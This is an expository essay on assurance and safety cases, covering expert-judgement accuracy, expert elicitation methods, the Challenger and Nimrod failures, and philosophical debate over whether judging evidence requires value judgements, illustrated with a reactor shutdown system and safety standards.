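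Checking a method's confidence figures against accidents would take a long time. Suppose claims that the method rates at 99 per cent are really true only 95 per cent of the time. A regulator who tracked 50 of them until the truth of each was known would still have about a 1 in 13 chance of finding them all true, and so seeing no sign of a problem. For many top claims, nobody ever learns whether they were true. A shutdown system that faces one real demand a year could fall far short of its target of 1 failure in 1,000 demands and still not fail during the years it is observed.

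Claims lower in the argument are easier to check. Later inspections often show whether a program contained unreachable code, whether the installed version was the one analysts had examined, or whether the simulator's signals matched the plant's. Researchers could ask assessors to record their confidence in several hundred such claims before the inspections, then compare it with the findings. They could do the same for parent claims one or two steps up, where the choice between averaging and multiplying already affects the result.

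## How accurate expert judgement is

The numbers in a confidence calculation mostly come from experts, so the result can only be as accurate as their judgement. Psychologists have compared expert judgement with outcomes for decades, mainly in medicine, psychology and forecasting, but hardly anyone has done so for safety cases.

### Judgement on the hardest points

Strigini (2004), in *Formalism and judgement in assurance cases*, accepts that judgement is unavoidable, because an argument that justified every small step would never end. A rigorous argument spells out the hard parts and leaves only the easy ones to judgement, but in his experience, people discussing whether a system is dependable often do the reverse. They use "expert judgement" to decide how much weight to give a good development process, or what a mass of dissimilar evidence shows overall.

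The experts may well be right. Strigini compared their judgements to systems that proved very dependable, although nobody could have shown this beforehand from how developers had managed and documented the work. But a reviewer needs a reason to trust a particular expert on a particular question, such as relevant experience and a record of accurate judgements in similar circumstances. Strigini found that safety cases seldom give such reasons, and he thought that in many important applications the reasons would not withstand scrutiny.

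He and his colleagues tried to make experts' reasoning explicit with Bayesian networks. Small networks helped them find mistakes in probabilistic arguments, but he reported three problems that better mathematics would not solve:

- **Limited comprehension.** A network looks easy to understand, so people may think they know what it means when they don't.
- **Excessive expectations.** People build models too complex for them to check, or even to understand.
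- **Undue reliance on results.** A result affects decisions even when people know it is untrustworthy.

Software can help with the first problem by showing an expert what follows from her numbers. If her network implies that a clean static analysis should lower her confidence, and this surprises her, either the network or her intuition is wrong. Strigini did not expect software to solve everything, because people may ignore its warnings.

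### Experts compared with formulas

The most extensive evidence on expert accuracy comes from studies in which experts and a statistical formula predict the same outcomes. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined the results of 136 such studies from medicine and psychology. On average, the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than the clinicians. They did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and substantially worse in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

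One reason experts make errors is that they are inconsistent. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), describe an experiment in which Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then worked out a formula to imitate each clinician's judgements. On new patients, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because the formulas were consistent. A model trained on an inspector's past decisions might be more accurate than she is for the same reason, though it would keep her biases.

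More recent medical evidence is more favourable to experts. Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) reviewed 41 studies that compared how well doctors and statistical models predicted patients' outcomes. They looked at two kinds of accuracy. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher risks to patients who go on to have the outcome, such as a heart attack, than to those who don't. Given one patient of each kind, the typical model gave the first a higher risk 73 per cent of the time, and the typical doctor 71 per cent. *Calibration* is whether the stated risks match the frequencies, so that about 20 in 100 patients with a stated risk of 20 per cent have the outcome. Only four studies compared calibration, and the models did better. Most of the 41 studies had a high risk of bias, so the comparison is far from settled.

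If safety assessors resemble these doctors, they may be fairly good at telling a strong safety case from a weak one, but less good at judging whether their confidence should be 95 per cent or 80 per cent. Conservative Bayesian inference depends on such confidence figures.

None of this shows that a formula would assess safety cases better than people do. Researchers mostly derived the medical formulas from records of many patients with known outcomes, and nobody has a comparable record for shutdown systems. A formula can sometimes work without such a record, since the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that adding up the relevant factors with equal weights is often more accurate than expert judgement. But somebody still has to know which factors are relevant, including any that the formula leaves out. Paul Meehl, who began this line of research in 1954, gave the example of a formula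 that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should overrule the formula.

### When to trust an intuition

Kahneman, who spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, expected to disagree with Klein, who had long studied people whose intuition works. But they agreed that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to contain reliable cues, and enough practice and feedback for a person to learn them.

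Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could recognise a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first could not say how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the cues they relied on, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. The researchers then used these cues to train new nurses.

Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition. Philip Tetlock followed experts' forecasts for years and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. An early twentieth-century doctor often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid, and checked his hunches by feeling their tongues. Because he did not wash his hands between patients, he was giving them the disease.

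People cannot tell by introspection which kind of intuition they have. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and felt sure that he knew how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt certain about each new candidate. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how well the information fits together, not on how good it is. Flimsy, repetitive evidence can therefore make people very confident. In the case for the shutdown system, the tests, the static analysis and the development record fit together well, partly because they all rely on the same specification.

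Hearing a number first can also distort a person's estimate, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Suppose researchers ask some people whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and others whether it costs more or less than $30,000. When both groups then estimate the average price, Kahneman and Klein would expect their answers to differ by about $35,000, half the gap between the anchors. In a safety case, the developer's claim of "1 in 1,000" may have the same effect on an assessor who is supposed to form her own view. Strigini feared that a weakly supported opinion would act as an anchor even after new experience had shown it to be wrong.

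### How much feedback safety assessors get

Safety assessors work in a fairly regular environment, since pipes, sensors and processors obey stable laws. But the systems they assess rarely face real demands, so assessors seldom learn whether their verdicts were right. A system claimed to fail on 1 demand in 1,000 might actually fail on 1 in 100. If an assessor accepts it and it faces ten demands in its working life, it still has about a 90 per cent chance of handling them all. If an assessor wrongly rejects a system, it never operates, so that mistake isn't discovered either.

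A long career would not help her much. Over 50 such systems and 500 demands, she should expect about five failures if every system were ten times worse than she thought, and at most one failure in two such careers if she were right. Pooling records across the industry could reveal that difference, but doing so might take decades and would not show which part of her reasoning was wrong. Meanwhile, she quickly finds out whether her colleagues agree with her. This teaches her what other assessors accept, which may differ from what is safe.

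An inspector does better on smaller questions. If she suspects that some code mishandles a failed sensor, engineers can test this within days. After hundreds of such tests, she may have become skilled at finding faults. Kahneman and Klein call this pattern "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm in most professions. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging hard data such as unpaid bills but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. An inspector's remark that a piece of code looks wrong therefore deserves more trust than her statement that the whole system is 95 per cent likely to meet its target. Kahneman and Klein also count recognising an unfamiliar situation as a mark of real expertise, so a regulator should take her seriously when she says she has never seen a design like this one.

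Engineers can be much less accurate than they think, as an experiment from the 1970s shows. Mary Ellen Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known geotechnical engineers how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each engineer gave a range with a 50 per cent chance of containing the answer. The researchers then raised the embankment until the foundation failed, at a height outside all seven ranges. If the ranges had been well calibrated and the errors independent, the chance of this would have been 1 in 128. More probably, the engineers shared a mistaken assumption, or their ranges were too narrow.

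### Delphi rounds

Asking several experts helps if their errors differ. Suppose nine experts each estimate a failure rate and are typically wrong by a factor of ten. If their errors are independent, the average of their estimates on a logarithmic scale is typically wrong by a factor of about two. But if half the variance in their errors comes from something they share, such as the same training, the factor is still between five and six.

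When experts meet to discuss an estimate, a senior or talkative member may sway the rest and make their errors more alike. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, among them Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to prevent this. A facilitator sends the same questions to every expert, and each answers privately with reasons. The facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts may revise their answers. After a few rounds, when the answers have stopped changing much, the facilitator usually reports the median.

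In an early exercise, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to reduce American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. Their later answers were much closer together, but nobody found out whether they were more accurate.

In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments whose questions had checkable answers. Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of individual answers in 12 studies, less accurate in 2 and about equal in 2. This is good evidence that exchanging reasons helps, but many of the participants were students answering general-knowledge questions. More rounds also won't reveal a hazard that everyone on a safety panel has overlooked.

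### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, proposed giving more weight to experts who have shown that they judge well. In his method, published in 1991, each expert gives three values for an uncertain quantity, chosen so that she thinks the true value has a 5 per cent chance of being below the lowest, a 50 per cent chance of being below the middle one and a 95 per cent chance of being below the highest. Some of the questions are "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts do not. For a panel on shutdown systems, a seed question might be how many sensors of a certain type failed at a plant last year.

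The analyst then gives each expert a calibration score and an information score. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The information score is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. In this invented example, three experts answer 20 seed questions. For each expert, half of the correct answers that fall outside her ranges are too high and half are too low, and the rest are split evenly above and below her middle values.

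| | Answers outside her range | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 2 of 20 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 35% |
| Expert B | 4 of 20 | 0.62 | 1.5 | 0.93 | 64% |
| Expert C | 8 of 20 | 0.006 | 2.0 | 0.012 | 1% |

Expert A is perfectly calibrated, since 2 answers in 20 should fall outside a 90 per cent range and 2 did. Expert B gets more weight than A because her ranges are much narrower and her four misses could easily be bad luck. Expert C has the narrowest ranges and would probably sound the most authoritative in a meeting, but her eight misses leave her with almost no weight. Cooke's method usually excludes such an expert.

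Abigail Colson and Cooke compared performance weights with equal weights in 2017, using 33 studies from the previous decade. Performance weighting did better in all but one study when they tested it on the same seed questions they had used to set the weights. That test favours performance weighting, so they also set the weights on 80 per cent of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weighting did better in 26 of the 33 studies on a combined score for calibration and information. In an earlier comparison by Robert Clemen, it did better in only 9 of 14 studies, and a method that was no better than equal weighting would do at least that well about one time in five.

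Colson and Cooke found that, on new questions, performance weighting gave ranges about twice as informative as equal weighting did, but its calibration was somewhat worse. A company planning its budget might accept that trade-off, but a regulator may prefer the wider range, because a range that is too narrow could lead her to accept an unsafe system.

She also has to assume that experts who do well on the seed questions will do well on the question she cares about. Someone who estimates sensor failures accurately has probably seen many of them, and may know much less about rare faults in new software. Even so, seed questions are one of the few ways to get the record of accurate judgement that Strigini asked for. They could also show that nobody on a panel is well calibrated.

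### What practitioners say they do

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on assurance cases for real systems, including cars, aircraft, trains and nuclear plants. The participants came from the researchers' own professional networks and had an average of 16 years' experience in assurance. One interviewer asked everyone the same prepared questions, and two analysts independently labelled the topics in each answer before comparing their labels.

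| Way of gaining confidence | Participants who had used it |
|---|---|
| Review by colleagues or independent reviewers | 19 |
| Looking for defeaters | 12 |
| Checklists | 9 |
| Examining each step of the argument in turn | 5 |
| A quantitative method on a real system | 2 |

One participant's organisation had already written safety cases for several releases of a product when it began looking for defeaters. It found about 25 problems it had missed, about a dozen of them hard to fix. This is only one person's recollection, but it concerns actual faults, unlike most evidence about these methods. Participants also complained that they did not know when to stop looking for defeaters.

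Thirteen of the 19 had a negative opinion of quantitative methods. Some thought the methods were unproven, or doubted that people could turn what they knew about a process into reliable inputs. One warned that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", since managers might trust it. Another imagined telling a regulator that confidence was 86 per cent and then having to explain where the figure came from. The methods also take considerable work. One of the Bayesian methods that Diemert and colleagues describe would need two numbers for each node, or about 1,000 for an industrial case they mention with about 500 nodes.

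These opinions help explain why practitioners avoid quantitative methods, but they are weak evidence about whether the methods are accurate, because few of the people interviewed had used one. Of the 13 critics, 11 knew of the methods but had never used one on a real system, one had not heard of them before the interview, and one had unclear experience. Of the two people who had used one, one found it helpful and the other gave no clear opinion.

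The evidence for peer review is no better. Every participant in the study used it, and many considered it essential, but one thought that people relied on it too much. None of them had measured how many faults reviewers miss, although they could do so by planting errors and counting how many go unnoticed.

*Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) also reports an email follow-up, which ten of the participants answered. At most two of them had used formal methods, such as theorem provers, to assess an assurance case, though four thought these might be useful. Diemert then designed a method, called Certus, to address the practitioners' objections. An assessor uses phrases such as "very high" to describe her belief in a claim, and each phrase has a mathematical definition that software uses to calculate belief in the top claim. Diemert tested, among other things, how changes in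 the inputs affect the results and whether the method can handle large arguments. These properties are useful, but they do not show whether claims with "very high" belief usually turn out to be true.

### Words and numbers in three failures

In early 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles in Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro, and reported that it had a "fair chance" of success. According to Peter Wyden's history of the Bay of Pigs invasion, the general who led the review had meant about 30 per cent, but the report left out the figure and President Kennedy's advisers took the phrase as encouragement. The invasion took place that April and collapsed within three days.

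Experts sometimes agree on a phrase but mean different odds by it. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, worked on a 1951 estimate that described a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". When he later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

Kennedy might have gone ahead even if the report had given the figure, since presidents sometimes accept poor odds. The figure would also have gone out of date, because the planners later moved the landing site and Kennedy cancelled some of the air strikes. The failure does not show that 30 per cent was accurate, because a plan with a 70 per cent chance of success also fails fairly often.

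The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The numbers that Bloomfield and Rushby criticise came from NASA's managers. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, found that the managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. He pointed out that at the managers' rate NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had flown 135 missions and lost two shuttles.

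The argument on the night before the launch, however, was mostly about the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53 °F (12 °C), the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that he could not quantify his concern when asked. The company's managers overruled the engineers.

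A simple count would have helped Boisjoly. The commission found signs of heat damage to the seals on all four flights at 63 °F or below, but on only three of the twenty warmer flights. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven flights with damage would include all four of the coldest is 35 in 10,626, or about 1 in 300. The people in the discussion had concentrated on the flights with damage. Some of those had been warm and some cold, so without the undamaged flights for comparison, temperature did not seem to matter.

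The managers' figure was misleading because it had no good data behind it. The engineers had data that would have supported their worry, but they did not analyse it fully. Boisjoly's judgement was right even though he could not justify it with numbers. One such case does not show that engineers' worries are usually right, because people forget the warnings that were not followed by a disaster. The managers' greater confidence fits the "uncertainty trough", a pattern Strigini mentions in which the people who use a technical estimate trust it more than the people who produced it.

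The third case involved an aircraft with a written safety case. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. The aircraft's safety case, finished the year before, described the potential for fuel leaks as "improbable", defined as likely to happen to only one or two aircraft during the life of the fleet. The Air Force's board of inquiry found that the fleet had been leaking fuel about 40 times a year.

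Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the later Nimrod Review, concluded in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems, the company that wrote most of it, had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. An assessor with either good intuition or a checklist might have noticed this.

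The Nimrod case is weak evidence about how accurate experts are when they try, because Haddon-Cave found that many of those involved had not tried very hard. It does show that defining a word numerically doesn't ensure that experts apply it correctly. "Improbable" had a much clearer meaning than "fair chance", but it was the wrong rating, and anyone who had compared it with the maintenance records could have found that out.

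## Whether judging support requires value judgements

Maintenance records could have shown that the Nimrod's fuel leaks were not "improbable", but not how improbable a leak has to be before a crew may fly. Anyone who accepts or rejects a claim on inconclusive evidence risks being wrong, which the philosopher Carl Hempel called "inductive risk". Some philosophers argue that deciding how much of this risk to run requires moral values, so even a technical assessment depends on them. Others think that an assessor can report how strong the evidence is and leave the value judgements to whoever makes the decision.

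### How sure is sure enough

Richard Rudner gave the best-known version of the argument in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never completely verifies one. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough, and Rudner thought the strength required depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should be surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

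Rudner thought this argument was better than the usual ones, which were that scientists choose their topics and have personal biases. A defender of value-free science can answer that choosing a topic comes before the science and that bias is a failing, but deciding that the evidence is strong enough is part of the scientific work itself.

Decision theory makes the argument exact. Suppose an assessor's probability that the shutdown system meets its target is p. Let L be the loss if she accepts the claim and it is false, and B the loss if she rejects it and it is true. If correct decisions cost nothing, her expected loss is (1 − p) × L from accepting and p × B from rejecting. Accepting is better when (1 − p) × L is less than p × B, which means when

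p > L / (L + B).

If wrongly accepting would be 99 times as bad as wrongly rejecting, L = 99B and the threshold is 0.99. Only the ratio matters, so the inspector doesn't have to put a price on an accident, but she does have to decide how many needless rejections would be as bad as one accident. Suppose the plant also has a second shutdown system that doesn't use a computer and would prevent nine in ten of the accidents. L falls to 9.9B and the threshold to about 0.91. An inspector with a confidence of 0.95 should accept the computer if the second system is there and refuse it otherwise.

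The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out the values that a threshold implies. Rudner wondered how sure the physicists of the Manhattan Project had been that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. According to the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him in 1959, the physicist Arthur Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about 3 in a million. By the formula, he should have thought this outcome about 333,000 times as bad as needlessly giving up the bomb. If we count only the 2.3 billion people then alive, that makes giving up the bomb as bad as about 7,000 deaths. Compton probably did not reason this way, and other physicists said that calculations had already ruled the chain reaction out. But anyone who sets a threshold of 3 in a million in order to minimise expected loss must accept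 that ratio.

Statisticians make a similar choice when they set a test's significance level. A textbook that Rudner quotes lists three levels in common use, 5 per cent, 1 per cent and 0.3 per cent, and says there is "nothing sacred" about them. The shutdown system would need about 3,000, 4,600 or 5,800 successful tests, respectively, to meet them. (These levels are not thresholds for p, because p also depends on the prior.) Nothing about the software determines which level the developer should use.

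### Leaving the decision to others

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require value judgements, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. He imagined a scientist testing a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor wants to give the vaccine to a child, and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. Suppose the probability that the batch is safe is 0.98, and the right threshold is 0.999 for the child and 0.9 for the monkey. The doctor may use the vaccine on too little evidence if the scientist accepts the batch, and the vet loses a vaccine that was good enough if she rejects it. Jeffrey thought she should tell them both the probability and let each decide.

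The threshold formula suggests that accepting, in Rudner's sense, is a kind of action, not a belief. Suppose people smell smoke and think there is a 2 per cent chance of a fire. If ignoring a real fire would be 99 times as bad as leaving the building for nothing, the threshold is 1 per cent, so they should leave. They act as if there were a fire while 98 per cent sure there isn't one.

Jeffrey admitted that his account doesn't look much like science, since physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations without attaching probabilities. It also fits safety inspectors less well than physicists. A safety case concerns a stated use in a stated environment, so the inspector usually knows what will happen if she accepts it. Jeffrey's problem of not knowing how a claim will be used does arise at lower levels of the safety argument, where the same claim may serve several cases. An expert who approves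 an Assurance 2.0 template about static analysis may not know whether developers will use it for a reactor or a ticket machine.

Rudner had already answered the proposal that scientists should only report probabilities. He argued that a scientist who determines that a hypothesis has a probability of 0.98 has accepted a second hypothesis, that the probability is 0.98, and that accepting this one also requires a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he considered this one of the most serious objections to his own view.

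His reply is right about having a degree of confidence. An assessor can be 98 per cent confident without first accepting a claim about her confidence, just as she can weigh 60 kilograms without accepting a claim about her weight. But she has to decide whether to put the figure in a report, which means judging whether she has checked it enough. Another week of checking is worth more if the reactor is near a city. So values can affect when she stops checking, even if they should not affect the figure she reports.

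### Accepting a claim for the sake of truth

Isaac Levi thought Jeffrey had given up too much. In *Must the Scientist Make Value Judgments?* (1960), he defended the ordinary view that scientists accept hypotheses, but denied that they need moral values to do so. Audi (1982) explains in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance* that Levi's main point was the difference between accepting a hypothesis and acting on it for some practical purpose. Someone who wants only the true answer still needs a minimum probability for accepting a hypothesis, but the rules of scientific inference might set that minimum. In 1960 Levi left open whether those rules would set the same minimum for every investigator.

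In *Gambling with Truth* (1967), Isaac Levi proposed that an investigator with n rival explanations should reject each one whose probability is below q/n. The number q, between 0 and 1, expresses how willing she is to risk error for a more informative answer. Suppose the shutdown system responds late, and an engineer gives a probability of 0.7 to a faulty timer card, 0.2 to a rare coincidence of signals and 0.1 to an error in the simulator.

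| q | Cut-off | What she accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | It was the card |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | It was the card or the coincidence |
| 0.2 | 0.07 | It was one of the three |

This calculation does not include harm, but the engineer still has to choose q based on how much she values information compared with avoiding error. That preference is a non-moral value, like simplicity and scope in Kuhn's account.

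Audi applies the distinction to Rudner's drug example. A scientist may accept that the drug is not toxic, intend to test it further and meanwhile refuse to support its general use. If she were dying and had no alternative, she might take it herself. Audi concludes that she can decide whether to accept the claim by a standard she adopted earlier on purely scientific grounds, and decide separately whether the drug should be used.

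This is a good defence of value-free belief, but safety decisions still involve values. When a regulator accepts a safety case, the plant is allowed to start operating. An inspector can believe the reliability claim by Levi's rule and still think the evidence is too weak to let the plant operate. To make that second judgement, she needs something like L and B.

### Values in the evidence itself

Rudner's argument shows that values help to set the threshold, but not that they should change how strongly the evidence supports the claim. The clean static analysis, for example, has a likelihood ratio of 4.75 whether the reactor is in a desert or a city. This suggests dividing the work so that assessors work out the support and others choose the threshold.

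The philosopher Heather Douglas has argued that the work cannot be divided so neatly. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, she recalls an older division between how scientists discover a hypothesis and how they justify it, which was meant to keep values out of the justification. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), she pointed out that scientists run inductive risks throughout a study, not just when they reach a conclusion.

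One of Douglas's examples is a 1978 study of rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists counted the tumours on slides of the rats' livers. Another pathologist examined the same slides in 1980 for the American Environmental Protection Agency, and a panel did so in 1990 for the paper industry. The three counts differed, and the panel's was the lowest. Some slides were borderline, and a pathologist who calls every borderline slide a tumour will make dioxin look more dangerous than one who doesn't. Douglas thought the pathologist should consider whether overcounting or undercounting tumours would be worse.

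The choice of model can matter as much. Suppose a large dose causes tumours in 10 per cent of rats, and scientists want to know the effect of a dose 100 times smaller. If the risk is proportional to the dose, the smaller dose will cause tumours in 1 rat in 1,000. If there is a safe dose and this one is below it, it will cause none. The results for large doses may fit both models.

How testers classify a borderline result can also change the assessment of the shutdown system. Suppose that in one of the 4,600 tests the system responded after almost exactly 10 milliseconds, its limit, and the testers' clock was not accurate enough to show whether it was late. If they count the test as a success, a system that fails on 1 demand in 1,000 would have about a 1 per cent chance of doing this well. If they count it as a failure, that chance rises to 5.6 per cent, because doing this well now allows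 one failure instead of none. The tests then demonstrate the target to 94 per cent confidence instead of 99.

A cautious tester might count the borderline test as a failure because missing a real failure would be worse than recording a false one. But a regulator who reads "94 per cent" may not know this and may demand 99 per cent because an accident would be so bad, which would count the same concern for safety twice. A tester who favoured the developer could count the test as a success, and the regulator would not know that either. It would be better to report 4,599 clear successes and one borderline result.

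Douglas's examples therefore show that values can alter the assessed support, but not that they must when an assessor could report both possibilities. Often there are too many possibilities to report. Ten borderline choices with two options each would give 1,024 versions of the result, and an assessment of a large program may involve hundreds of such choices. Someone has to settle most of them, and when the evidence leaves a choice open, it is reasonable to consider the consequences. Douglas argues that values may affect how much evidence a scientist asks for, but that a scientist may not treat wanting a conclusion to be true as a reason to believe it.

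### Coarse words and careful hedges

Assessors also have to express their confidence in a form other people can use. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* revives Rudner's conclusion by looking at how scientists have to report results to policymakers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), for example, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66 per cent and "very likely" for at least 90. An author whose probability is 93 per cent can look up the word, but one who can say only that it lies between 85 and 95 per cent has to choose. "Likely" would be true but might lead a government to do too little, while "very likely" might be false.

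Steele also strengthens Rudner's reply about probabilities by distinguishing private from public decisions. A scientist may simply find herself with a certain degree of confidence, but she is responsible for how she words a published report, which affects other people. This argument is convincing when advisers have to use a coarse scale. It is less convincing if they may write "between 85 and 95 per cent", although hurried readers may reduce even that to a single word.

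Gregor Betz's *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) recommends hedging a doubtful claim until nobody could reasonably doubt it. Betz thinks scientists can do this by giving a range, stating the claim's assumptions or saying only that something is possible. For the shutdown system, an assessor might write that the tests demonstrate the target to 99 per cent confidence *if* the simulated demands match real ones and the testers recognised every failure. She can be sure of this conditional claim however bad an accident would be.

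A critic can reply that the assessor still has to decide when the hedge is wide enough. Betz answers that some claims are so well supported that nobody needs to weigh the consequences before accepting them. That seems right for the arithmetic of the tests, but the most certain claims may be useless. "The system fails on somewhere between none and all of its demands" is beyond doubt, but a regulator can't base a decision on it. With the more useful claim, the regulator has to decide whether the assumptions are true, and may know less about the simulator than the assessor does.

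Stamenkovic (2023) takes a middle position, arguing that scientists should minimise the influence of such values when they accept or reject claims, but shouldn't expect to eliminate it. One traditional reason for minimising it is to respect the autonomy of the people who use the results. Regulators and residents who receive p can apply their own thresholds to it. If the assessor has already adjusted p to suit her own values, they can't undo the adjustment unless she has told them about it.

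### Choices that engineers have already written down

Rudner thought that making value judgements without noticing them leaves part of the scientific method "out of control". Engineers have partly dealt with this problem by writing the judgements into standards. DO-178C, for example, sets its levels for airliner software by how bad the effects of a failure could be. *Assurance Cases and their Evidence Arguments* (Rushby, 2016) gives the number of objectives at each level.

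| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as a crash | 71 |
| B | Hazardous, with serious injuries or a few deaths | 69 |
| C | Major, with more work for the crew and perhaps some injuries | 62 |
| D | Minor, such as a slight increase in the crew's work | 26 |

The levels also differ in how many objectives must involve someone independent of the developer, from around thirty at Level A to a handful at Level D. A developer who meets all 26 objectives at Level D has not shown that the software is as trustworthy as Level A software. The committee decided that weaker support was enough when less was at stake, as Rudner's argument would suggest. Rushby finds it reasonable to spend effort in proportion to the risk, but wants to know how much less confidence the lower levels provide.

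Level D lowers the threshold for the argument and, as Rushby points out, also drops the detailed requirements that lie between the high-level ones and the code. The assessor then has to trust that the code meets the high-level requirements, without the intermediate step that could be checked at Level A. So a decision about how much assurance is worth paying for also changes what evidence there is to assess.

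The international standard IEC 61508, for industrial safety systems, has four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). For a system that acts only occasionally, each level covers a range of failure probabilities:

| Level | Chance of failure on a demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

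Choosing the level is partly arithmetic. Suppose a plant's two shutdown systems face one demand a year, and its owner and the regulator can tolerate an accident once in 100,000 years. The two systems together may then fail on at most 1 demand in 100,000. If one fails on 1 in 1,000, the other may fail on at most 1 in 100 of the demands that the first one misses. Engineers cannot calculate the tolerable accident rate from the design, because it depends on how bad the accident would be and what people will accept.

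British law adds a duty to reduce risk as far as is "reasonably practicable". The idea predates the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which applied it widely. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed, the Court of Appeal compared the risk with the cost of preventing it. An employer could refuse a precaution only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk. Engineers describe a risk reduced to this level as "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

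Suppose an accident that would kill ten people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, and an extra sensor would halve that chance for the plant's remaining 30 years. The sensor would save 10 × 0.00005 × 30 = 0.015 lives on average. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, which is close to the figure British officials use, the benefit is £30,000. To refuse a sensor that costs £200,000, the employer has to show that the cost is *grossly* disproportionate to this benefit. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator, suggested at the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station that a cost might have to be about 2 times the benefit where the risk to the public was low, and about 10 times where it was high. The employer could refuse the sensor with a factor of 2, which gives a limit of £60,000, but would have to buy it with a factor of 10, which gives a limit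 of £300,000.

Two assessors could agree on every probability in this example and still disagree about the sensor, because they use different values for a life or for the factor. Writing the figures down at least lets them see where they differ, but it doesn't show that the figures are right. An assessor who has used the same figures for twenty years may also forget that someone chose them.

### Who bears the risk and who sets the threshold

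L and B are totals, so the threshold formula does not show who would suffer each loss. Suppose wrongly accepting a system would do £990 million of damage, mostly to the plant's neighbours, and wrongly rejecting it would cost the owner £10 million. The threshold is 0.99 if everyone's losses are counted. But if the owner would pay for only £90 million of the damage, the threshold that best serves the owner is 90 / (90 + 10), or 0.90. An owner who is 95 per cent confident would want to go ahead, and the neighbours would have good reason to object.

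This is a reason for regulators to set limits, some of which depend on who bears the risk. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), HSE suggested that the highest tolerable risk of death was about 1 in 1,000 a year for workers, but 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. Workers are paid and know something about the hazards, whereas someone living near the plant may get nothing in return. The factor of ten reflects a view about fairness, which evidence about the plant could not confirm or refute.

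*A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2023) proposes a separate assurance case for such questions. Its main claim is that using the system is ethically acceptable, which the paper defines as meaning that no one affected could reasonably reject the decision to use it. The developer lists the benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy for each affected group, and must then argue that their distribution is fair.

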